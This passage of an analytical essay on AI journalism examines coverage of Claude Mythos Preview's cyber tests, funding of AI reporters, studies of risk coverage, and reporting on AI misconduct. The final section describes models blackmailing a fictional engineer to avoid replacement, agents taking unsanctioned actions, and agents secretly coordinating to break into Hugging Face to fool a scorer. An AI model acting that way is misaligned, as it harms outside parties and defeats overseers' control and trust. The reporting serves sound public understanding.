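The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had early access to the model and published its results within about a week in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Testers first gave the model "capture the flag" exercises, in which it had to break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

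The testers then used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

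AISI also explained how the tests differed from a real attack. The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

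These results gave reporters the test conditions, the number of attempts and a comparison with an earlier model. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that they also supported Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. But AISI had used its own test systems and had not counted flaws in real software, so the claim of "thousands" still needed checking.

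More than a week after the announcement, Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* combined AISI's results with interviews. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, said that a large fraction of professors in the field thought the model was about what they had expected. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the attack tests to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Scientific American judged the danger real, "if more bounded than the company has implied".

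Headlines can also make independent results sound more dramatic. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, although AISI's post did not use the word. The article did quote AISI's description of the test conditions.

Tom's Hardware traced the claim of "thousands" of flaws to Anthropic's technical documents and found that the company had extrapolated from 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. In about 90% of those, the contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier pointed out that Anthropic had not said how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. That rate matters because if a tool produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them.

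By 22 May, there were figures that partly answered him. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gave these numbers for 281 open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 |
| Reports sent to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
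| Fixes made by the projects | 97 |

About 9% of the reviewed reports were therefore false alarms. The rate for the other 21,119 could be higher or lower, depending on how the firms chose which reports to review. Some of the real flaws may be minor, and some may already have been known, because Anthropic counts a report as correct even if somebody else found the flaw first.

The reported flaws that hadn't been fixed may still have been real. Anthropic said that verifying and fixing each flaw took people a lot of time, and that some maintainers had no capacity to spare. Fortune reported that Mozilla separately said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. It would be wrong to report either that AI had found 23,000 security flaws or that it had found only 97.

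In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport questioned whether Mythos Preview's abilities were new. He noted that Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 in almost the same words, with "over 500" in place of "thousands". He is right that earlier models could find unknown flaws. But AISI had tested both models on the same network, and Mythos Preview got considerably further, so it had improved on Opus 4.6.

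Some of AISI's reassuring results soon went out of date. In May, it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A reporter who repeated in June that the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower would have been wrong. The Decoder's headline, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, was accurate, but "all" referred to only two simulations.

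The story did get some of the follow-up that Porto finds missing. The New York Times returned to it in May, in an article The Star republished as *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026). But Mythos was unusually famous and a government institute had tested it, neither of which is true of most claims in a system card.

### Donors who pay for AI reporting

Checking claims takes time, and few reporters cover AI full time. *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites an estimate by Shakeel Hashim of the Tarbell Center that about 20 reporters worldwide do, and that roughly 100 more cover it part time. Tarbell has elsewhere estimated "just a few dozen" full-time reporters. Both figures are estimates from an organisation that raises money to increase the number of reporters covering AI.

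Tarbell, which began in 2022, places early-career journalists in newsrooms and pays them. Its 2025 fellowship offered $50,000 and a nine-month placement. Its fellows have worked at outlets including Bloomberg, Time, NBC News, The Guardian and the Los Angeles Times. The 2025 group had 16 fellows, up from seven the year before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. If Hashim's estimate is roughly right, the 2025 group is a large addition to the beat.

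Tarbell also gives grants to experienced reporters, including freelancers. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*, reported that the grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and could pay for the reporters' own time.

Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up to give away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given between $100,000 and $1 million. All three have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Many of its members consider advanced AI a possible threat to human survival. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists smaller donors, including family foundations.

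A story by a Tarbell fellow at NBC News brought the arrangement to wider attention in 2025. The fellow reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofit organisations that criticised it. One organisation in the story, the Future of Life Institute, helps to fund Tarbell. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC added a note about the connection. Tani did not report that OpenAI had identified an error in the story.

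Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, told Semafor that Tarbell keeps donors away from its fellows' work and never directs what the fellows cover. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media said the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. Coefficient Giving said it was not involved in coverage decisions.

These replies address whether donors control the stories, but not why NBC's readers learned of the connection only after OpenAI complained. An outlet can be fully independent and still tell readers that an organisation in the story helps pay the reporter.

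Tani credited the fellows with scoops but advised editors to think carefully before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view on the subject. He disclosed that his own outlet had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow. He asked a media ethics specialist for an opinion, but the specialist had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined to comment.

### Deals and lawsuits with AI companies

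News organisations also take money from the companies they report on. In July 2023, OpenAI agreed to license the Associated Press's archive of news stories for training, as Inquirer Technology's *AP, other news organizations develop standards for use of AI in newsrooms* (2023) reported. Under an agreement with Axios, OpenAI gets access to part of Axios's archive, helps pay for its expansion into several cities and supplies it with AI tools. Axios's *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) disclosed the agreement and said Axios had editorial independence.

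Other publishers, including The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital, are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. A newspaper may therefore have a financial interest in a company's success or in its defeat in court, and readers of a story about that company should know which.

AI companies also support journalism through training and local news programmes. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft put up $10 million for a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local journalism, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Half of that was software and credits rather than cash, ProPublica explained when it joined the programme. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced training and other support for journalists and students, starting with journalism schools at the City University of New York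 and Northwestern University.

The Lenfest programme is meant to help newsrooms use AI, so it influences coverage less directly than paying someone to report on AI would. But the amounts are large for a struggling industry, and a publisher that relies on the money might hesitate to offend the company providing it.

### Weiss-Blatt's case for more disclosure

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies media coverage of technology, wants reporters to explain the background of anyone who warns about AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she focuses on effective altruism and the overlapping rationality movement, which grew up around online forums about better reasoning. Leading figures in both see advanced AI as a threat to human existence. Weiss-Blatt argues that three wealthy donors, Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, enabled hundreds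 of organisations devoted to this danger, and that news stories rarely mention them.

She proposes that reporters ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. For example, a story about the Future of Life Institute's lobbying could mention that the institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. She isn't asking reporters to reject every warning from these movements.

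Her proposal would help readers judge how independent a story's sources are. A story may quote warnings from three organisations, and readers will probably take them for three separate opinions. If the same donor supports all three, or their staff learned the argument from the same few writers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

A donor's motives don't show whether a warning is correct. A reporter who describes a group's funding but never examines its argument gives readers a reason to distrust the group without helping them judge the danger. The tests of accuracy, such as whether the evidence supports the claim, are the same no matter who paid for the work.

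Weiss-Blatt focuses on people who warn of disaster. She argues that they differ from AI optimists, who build things, because they try to stop other people's work. But her questions are just as useful when an investor says that fears of AI are exaggerated. Her own evidence also makes the division less clear. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, boasting that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, an announcement from one of those companies may need the same background information as a campaign group's warning.

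Reporters can't fit a history of two movements into every story. They can mention a financial connection whenever a funder, partner or legal opponent of the outlet appears in the article, and give the wider background when a source's warning is the main subject. Some already disclose personal connections. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a column on Mythos, stated near the top that the writer's fiancé worked at Anthropic.

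### Whether the money changed the coverage

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It noted that many of their angles were popular with effective altruists. But it did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who also write about safety and regulation. Its examples included deepfakes, cheating, bias and the energy used by data centres, which also worry many people outside effective altruism. It found some favourable stories about AI too, and Tani noted that fellows had criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

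The review therefore doesn't show that donors changed what the fellows wrote. Even if fellows wrote differently from other reporters, that might be because people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply. *The Case for Journalism on AI* encouraged readers of a forum for effective altruists to apply for the fellowship.

The evidence about the licensing deals is no better. A researcher could compare an outlet's stories about OpenAI before and after the outlet signed a deal with those of similar outlets that never signed one. The people rating the stories would have to be unaware of which outlets had signed. Neither Tarbell's critics nor the companies' critics have produced a study like this.

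Funding can affect which stories get reported. Tarbell's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* invites proposals on subjects including biosecurity, working conditions inside AI companies and lobbying. Tarbell says it pays for stories "that would otherwise go unreported". If that is true, its donors have changed what gets covered, even if they have never influenced what an article says.

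## What does the coverage look like when it is measured?

In the news samples that researchers have analysed, stories about the harms of AI are mostly about jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination. Human extinction comes up in a small minority of these stories. Warnings of every kind became more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The samples cover different outlets and years, and the numbers depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

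### Six kinds of risk in 27 countries

The preprint *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers searched GDELT, a database of world news, for 41 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". They kept articles from national news outlets that a ratings website had assessed for political leaning. Their software could download only about a quarter of these, because the rest had disappeared or required a subscription or registration. That left 42,853 articles from 168 outlets. About 43% came from the United States, and between 11% and 12% each came from India and Britain.

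GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did most of the sorting. It first judged whether each article described an effect of AI on people, organisations or society. It then summarised each negative effect in one sentence and put each summary into one of about 30 categories, which the researchers merged into 12. An article counted towards every category that contained at least one of its summaries.

The model found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles. To check the results, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand. They reported detailed results only for the six categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70% of the cases they had found.

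| Category | Examples | Share of articles reporting a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, hate speech, help with weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
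| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore ranks fifth of six. The share of articles mentioning it was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. Outlets rated as right-wing mentioned it in 9.1% of these articles, and left-wing outlets in 6.8%. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press was more concerned with harms people could already see than with what public figures said about superintelligence.

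The ranking supports that conclusion for 2022 to 2024, but it leaves out half of the 12 categories. One omitted category, system and operational risks, covers malfunctions, security flaws and unsafe uses in fields such as transport and medicine. It had the third-highest number of negative effects. GPT-4o had found only 49% of the cases in this category that the researchers found by hand. When all 12 categories are ranked by the number of separate effects, existential risk comes ninth.

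The 7.2% may also be too high. In the hand-sorted sample, the researchers put 38 summaries under existential risk. GPT-4o found nearly all of those, but it used the label about 48 times, so roughly a quarter of its matches were wrong. The instructions printed in the preprint might explain some of these errors, because they mistakenly define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, in almost the same words as the category before. If GPT-4o received that text, it probably relied on the category's name, since it still found nearly all the right cases.

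### Six countries and the politics of American outlets

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study by the same researchers, used a different set of categories to classify 12,385 articles reporting negative effects of AI. The articles came from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk into seven broad groups. The study used the same news database and AI model as the 27-country study and covered the same months, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

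In the six countries combined, 36% of the articles mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm, and 33% mentioned malicious use, such as fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20%, system safety and failures in 19%, misinformation in 19%, privacy and security in 15%, and people's dependence on AI in 9%.

The ranking of risks varied by country. In Britain, malicious use came first, at 38.0%, narrowly ahead of socioeconomic and environmental harm. In South Africa, malicious use was well behind that category, at 32.5% against 44.7%. But 72% of the South African articles came from one outlet, the Daily Maverick, and 71% of the Israeli ones came from The Jerusalem Post. A national figure that depends so heavily on one outlet may mainly show what that newsroom likes to cover.

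Neither study shows much about how often the press covers AI systems that cheat or AI help with biological weapons. The MIT classification puts reward hacking and human extinction under system safety and failures, along with chatbots' ordinary mistakes. It puts weapons development under malicious use, along with online scams. The 27-country study put instructions for building biological weapons under content safety, along with sexual images and hate speech. Coverage of any of these categories could rise without any increase in coverage of the dangers that interest AI safety researchers.

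To compare American outlets by political leaning, Allaham and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. These are the results for four of the seven groups:

| Risk mentioned | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
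| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Left-wing and right-wing outlets often meant different things by the same kind of risk. On discrimination, left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition match. Right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. On system safety, left-wing outlets wrote about how easily users could get around ChatGPT's restrictions, while right-wing outlets focused on AI that might wipe out humanity. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the contrast and did not count how often each type of story appeared.

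The right-wing group was also small, with about 460 articles, 430 of them from five websites, including Hot Air and the Daily Caller. Forbes and Fox Business were in a separate centre-right group, which mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm more often than any other group, at 40.2%. The results for right-wing outlets therefore can't be generalised to conservative media as a whole.

British research has produced mixed results on whether coverage differs with an outlet's politics. In 2018, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Allaham and colleagues note that a 2023 study of British headlines about AI and ChatGPT found no strong polarisation.

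### Warnings before and after ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The articles came from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail, Fox News and The Times of India. The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold, although the researchers report a tenfold rise in media attention in their abstract.

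The researchers used frame semantics, a method that groups words by the kind of situation they evoke. For example, "warn", "warned" and "warning" all evoke a situation in which a speaker alerts someone to a danger. In the sentence "Artists warn against AI-generated images", the artists are the speaker and the images are the topic. Linguists call each type of situation a semantic frame, which is much narrower than the frame of a news story. Software labelled 420,155 instances of these frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

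Frame semantics gives more detail than sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative the language is. A sentence about a robbery and one about a risky medical treatment may both score as negative, but frame semantics groups them separately.

Warnings rose from 37 to 845. Much of that increase came from growth in AI coverage, but warnings also tripled as a share of all situations found. The share involving danger of any kind, including crime and weapons, rose less, from 1.76% to 2.19%.

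The share of articles with at least one such situation rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. This figure is harder to interpret because the average article also mentioned AI more often after the release (11.8 times, up from 8.8), which gave it more chances to include a danger.

The study also found that sentences mentioning a danger without naming who or what might be harmed, such as "Ministers discussed the risks of AI", grew to 1.87 times their earlier share. Sentences whose wording requires naming who or what is exposed, such as "Pensioners are vulnerable to AI scams", grew to 1.39 times theirs.

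Two of the researchers then read 400 sentences about danger, half from before the release and half from after. They classified AI as the threat in 31% to 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% to 67.5% of the later ones. Very broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13–16% to 28–30.5%. Specific abuses, such as fraud, also became more common.

A reader can't check a vague statement about "the dangers of AI", which might refer to cheating in exams or to extinction. But the software analyzed only sentences that mentioned AI by name, and an article may have explained the danger in the next sentence, so the figures probably overstate how much was left vague. They are better evidence of an increase, since the same limitation applied before and after the release.

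Ryazanov and colleagues describe the later coverage as "more cautious and even alarmist". They did not compare the warnings with the evidence for them, so the study shows that warnings became more frequent but not that they were exaggerated. Given the timing, ChatGPT very likely caused much of the change, but the study does not prove that it did.

The term "artificial general intelligence" usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, though some writers also use it for superintelligence. The share of articles mentioning it was surprisingly steady, at about 1.9% both before and after the release. But the number of these articles rose from 15 to 100, so a daily news reader would have come across the idea much more often.

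### Inevitable rather than simply hyped

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in three leading newspapers: The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. They found fascination with systems such as ChatGPT, but also uncertainty and reports of power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Magalhães and Smit dispute the common complaint that journalists simply hyped AI.

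According to the study, the newspapers shared a belief in "open-ended technological inevitability". They presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as unknown. An optimist who expects AI to cure diseases and a pessimist who expects it to destroy jobs can both write this way, without asking whether anyone could decide not to use it.

Magalhães argues that this served the interests of the big technology companies. He wanted newspapers to give more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies are developing and introducing AI. That is partly a political judgement, and he accepts that the companies have the power to make AI hard to avoid. A reporter who describes AI as hard to avoid may therefore be right, but it is a mistake to leave out the people making the choices. "AI will replace call-centre staff" makes the change sound as if nobody chose it, whereas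 "Three banks plan to replace call-centre staff with AI" shows readers who is responsible and whom they could try to persuade.

The University of Manchester gives no figures for how often the newspapers presented AI as inevitable. The study is evidence that this way of writing about AI is common, but readers can't compare its finding with the percentages in the other studies.

It also fits better than it first seems with the older view that industry leads the coverage. That view rests mainly on the 2018 British count, in which most stories were about companies' products and announcements. A newspaper can quote many critics and still accept the companies' assumption that the technology is coming whatever people do. The main disagreement is over tone. If companies set the agenda, one might expect mostly favourable stories, but Magalhães and Smit found a good deal of tension and doubt.

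The before-and-after study weakly supports the view that industry leads. Words for people in charge, such as "CEO", rose by about 70% as a share of all the situations found. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, increased industry's dominance of the debate. But their count includes political leaders as well as executives, and they did not check who was quoted.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

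The studies' findings differ partly because they looked at different newspapers. Ryazanov and colleagues left out The New York Times because it charges for access, while Magalhães and Smit studied only leading newspapers, including the Times. Popular free websites may carry more short items about scams and deepfakes of celebrities, and newspapers with specialist reporters may carry more about regulation, though none of the studies tested this.

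The results also depend on the years studied. Most research from before ChatGPT found the coverage positive overall, according to the review by Ryazanov and colleagues, but those older studies disagreed about the trend. One, which covered only The New York Times, found that coverage had become more optimistic since 2010. Another, which also included technology publications, found that it had grown gradually more negative over the same decade.

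Percentages can also change a great deal depending on the base. In the 27-country study, existential risk appears in 7.2% of articles that report a negative effect and makes up 3.5% of all the negative effects listed. The articles that mention it, about 1,180 of them, are 2.8% of all 42,853 articles about AI in the sample. All three figures are correct, but campaigners could cite 2.8% to argue that the press neglects extinction or 7.2% to argue that it is obsessed with it.

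Automatic classification adds errors that don't show in a precise-looking percentage. When Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o's summaries by hand, they judged that 97 of the 1,060 described no negative effect. GPT-4o classified only about 5% of those correctly and put the rest into a category of harm. Across all categories, the researchers judged 14.6% of the summaries to be plainly misclassified. GPT-4o scored 0.60 in this study and 0.90 in the six-country one, on a standard measure that combines missed cases and false matches and where 1 is perfect.

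A larger problem is that both studies count mentions. Suppose one newspaper runs a long article headlined "Could AI kill us all?" with one paragraph about privacy, and another runs a long article about privacy that mentions extinction in its last sentence. The method records the same two risks for both. GPT-4o assigned the category from its own one-sentence summary, which omits the headline, the photograph and how much space each risk received.

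AI may also be a minor subject in many of the articles that a keyword search finds. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, collected 371,312 newspaper articles averaging 789 words. They analysed only the text within two sentences of a search term, which averaged 84 words.

A person can judge an article's emphasis by reading the whole article, but can't do this for tens of thousands of them. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that several of the close-reading studies used between 40 and 136 articles. Human readers also disagree. When two of the researchers sorted the sentences about danger, they agreed on a little over three-quarters of them. The best design would probably use software to find the relevant articles and several people to judge what a random sample of them stressed.

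### No sample reaches 2026

None of the samples in this research goes past October 2024, when those in the two studies by Allaham and colleagues end. The three-newspaper study stops in September 2023 and the before-and-after study in May 2023. Anthis and colleagues published in October 2026 but used newspaper articles only up to June 2024.

All of these samples therefore end before the incidents of 2026 and the coverage of Claude Mythos Preview. Reporters and campaigners who cite the 7.2% for existential risk should include its dates, because it doesn't measure how much attention the danger gets now. The categories may also need to change, because "loss of control" could cover both a prediction that people will lose control of AI and a report that an AI agent has ignored an order to stop. A new study could separate the two by recording each story's claim status, such as forecast or event.

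## How is it reported when an AI system cheats or breaks rules?

Headlines tend to use the same few verbs whether an AI system breaks a rule in a thought experiment, in a simulated office, in a test with a live internet connection or on another company's computers. Four cases from 2023 to 2026 cover this range, and in each one readers can compare the news coverage with what the people involved first said or published.

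### The drone that killed nobody

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone whose software earned points for destroying enemy missile sites. A human operator sometimes ordered it to spare a site, which lost it points, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for this, it instead destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

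This would be a textbook case of specification gaming. As in OpenAI's boat race, the score rewarded hits and left out something everyone took for granted. Unlike the boat race, though, the drone test never took place. The society published a summary of the talk, and Vice reported it under the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Guardian changed its headline to "US air force denies running simulation in which AI drone 'killed' operator".

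The mistake was to report an imagined scenario as a simulation that had been run. A person who skimmed the Vice headline might have thought someone had died, though even a real simulation would have killed no one.

Reporters had a named official describing the test in the past tense, which is better sourcing than many AI stories have. But they lacked a date, a written report or anyone who had watched the test. The Air Force quickly denied the story when reporters asked, so a call before publication would probably have stopped it.

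A technology journalist writing in Fast Company Middle East's *POV* listed the drone story as one of three AI stories that the media had got wrong in a single week, and blamed tiredness and the pressure to be first. The journalist called the original write-up a "shady blog post", which seems unfair because a serving officer made the error, and the society only reported what he told its audience.

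Readers who learn that the drone story was false may wrongly conclude that specification gaming is also made up. Researchers have recorded dozens of cases in systems that were actually run.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests

Anthropic ran its blackmail tests with a fictional company and engineer. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes the first version. The model played an assistant at an invented company and received emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

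The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

Anthropic published caveats alongside the figure. It had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Given more options, the model generally preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic said that such extreme behaviour was rare and hard to produce, though more common than in its earlier models.

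A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which extended the test to 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They also warned that placing the important facts unusually close together may have drawn the models' attention to blackmail.

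TechCrunch covered the system card under the headline "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Neither headline mentions a test, so a reader could easily picture Anthropic's own staff receiving threats. Both articles explained the main caveat, that the scenario left the model little choice, but people who saw only the headlines missed it.

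A report should also say that the 84% is a share of the runs of one scenario. The figure shows that this particular set of emails reliably produces the behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often an AI assistant will threaten somebody in an actual office. The 84% and 96% came from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show that the model got worse within a month.

It would also be wrong to dismiss the result as play-acting. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the model had been performing for its testers, one would expect it to blackmail more often when it wrote that it was being tested. The comparison isn't conclusive, because what a model writes may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

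A headline could carry the essential facts in about a dozen words: "AI model blackmailed fictional engineer in test that left it few options".

### Ten runs in 122

In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that had tested Claude Mythos Preview, reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. The agents had internet access, and the safeguards were off.

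AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.5% to 14%, so the second digit of "8.2%" means little. Dividing the total of 19 unsanctioned actions by 122 gives 16%, but this overstates the share of runs with such an action because some runs had more than one.

A headline such as "AI agents go rogue in UK government tests" would tell readers that the agents exceeded their instructions and that this happened in tests. Whether or not "rogue" is fair, the headline omits how often this happened and that the agents had their safeguards off and internet access on. Turning the safeguards off makes the result less informative about the product that customers use, while internet access means an unsanctioned action could affect somebody outside the test. A report that mentions only the safeguards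 makes the finding look less serious than it was, and one that mentions only the internet access makes it look more alarming.

The headline "8% of AI agents go rogue" would misreport a share of test runs as a share of all agents. The percentage also doesn't show how serious the unsanctioned actions were. "Unsanctioned" could describe anything from opening the wrong web page to damaging someone's computer, so a story should describe one or two of the actions and say whether anybody outside the test noticed.

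### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent was a separate run of a model with its own task, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

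Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. The company could remove non-public information from their text, but they wrote that, apart from the gaps they pointed out, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

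They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, ran the rest.

A reporter could truthfully write that few agents took part in the attack or that nearly all of those that heard about it did. Even if "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of the agents that OpenAI launched. But once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined it. The 90% figure is better evidence of what happens when agents like these can communicate.

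The conditions were unusual. The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program by using one particular flaw, and its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved that way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The company had also trained the research model to be highly persistent, and it ran both models without the safeguards in its customers' versions.

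OpenAI reported that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This matters to customers, but the finding comes from the company's own experiments after the incident, so a story that uses it should attribute it to OpenAI.

### What the agents were after

In the simplest version of the story, the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) gave this version on 29 July, and so did OpenAI in its August report, writing that the agents looked for solutions online.

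Wijk and colleagues found a stranger motive for the attack on Hugging Face, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how an automated scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. But their instructions warned that they would fail if they used any method except the intended one, and they concluded that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Many agents already believed that their own task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution.

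The scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had and passed.

OpenAI's explanation and the investigators' are partly compatible. Both describe reward hacking, and 700 agents may not all have had the same aim. OpenAI's report describes agents asking on the first day for public material about the test. But the investigators' account of the main motive is better supported for now. It rests on about 1,300 agent transcripts, which include the models' written reasoning, and the investigators explain why a search for answers alone doesn't fit the evidence.

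Still, a careful story would mention a weakness in the evidence. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They called such agents "often unreliable", caught a number of errors, and warned that the model might have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. The finding doesn't support a stronger verb than "seemed", which is the word the investigators used.

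Fortune's July article had the subheading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". This stated a guess as fact, since the article said only that the models "may not have even considered" the work to be cheating. Fortune could not have known in July that the claim was wrong, but the investigators later found that agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and had joined it anyway.

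### Which dates are right

Published accounts place the incident in May, in July or across three months, partly because the word "incident" covers several events. This is the sequence according to OpenAI and The Record, a news site that covers computer security:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
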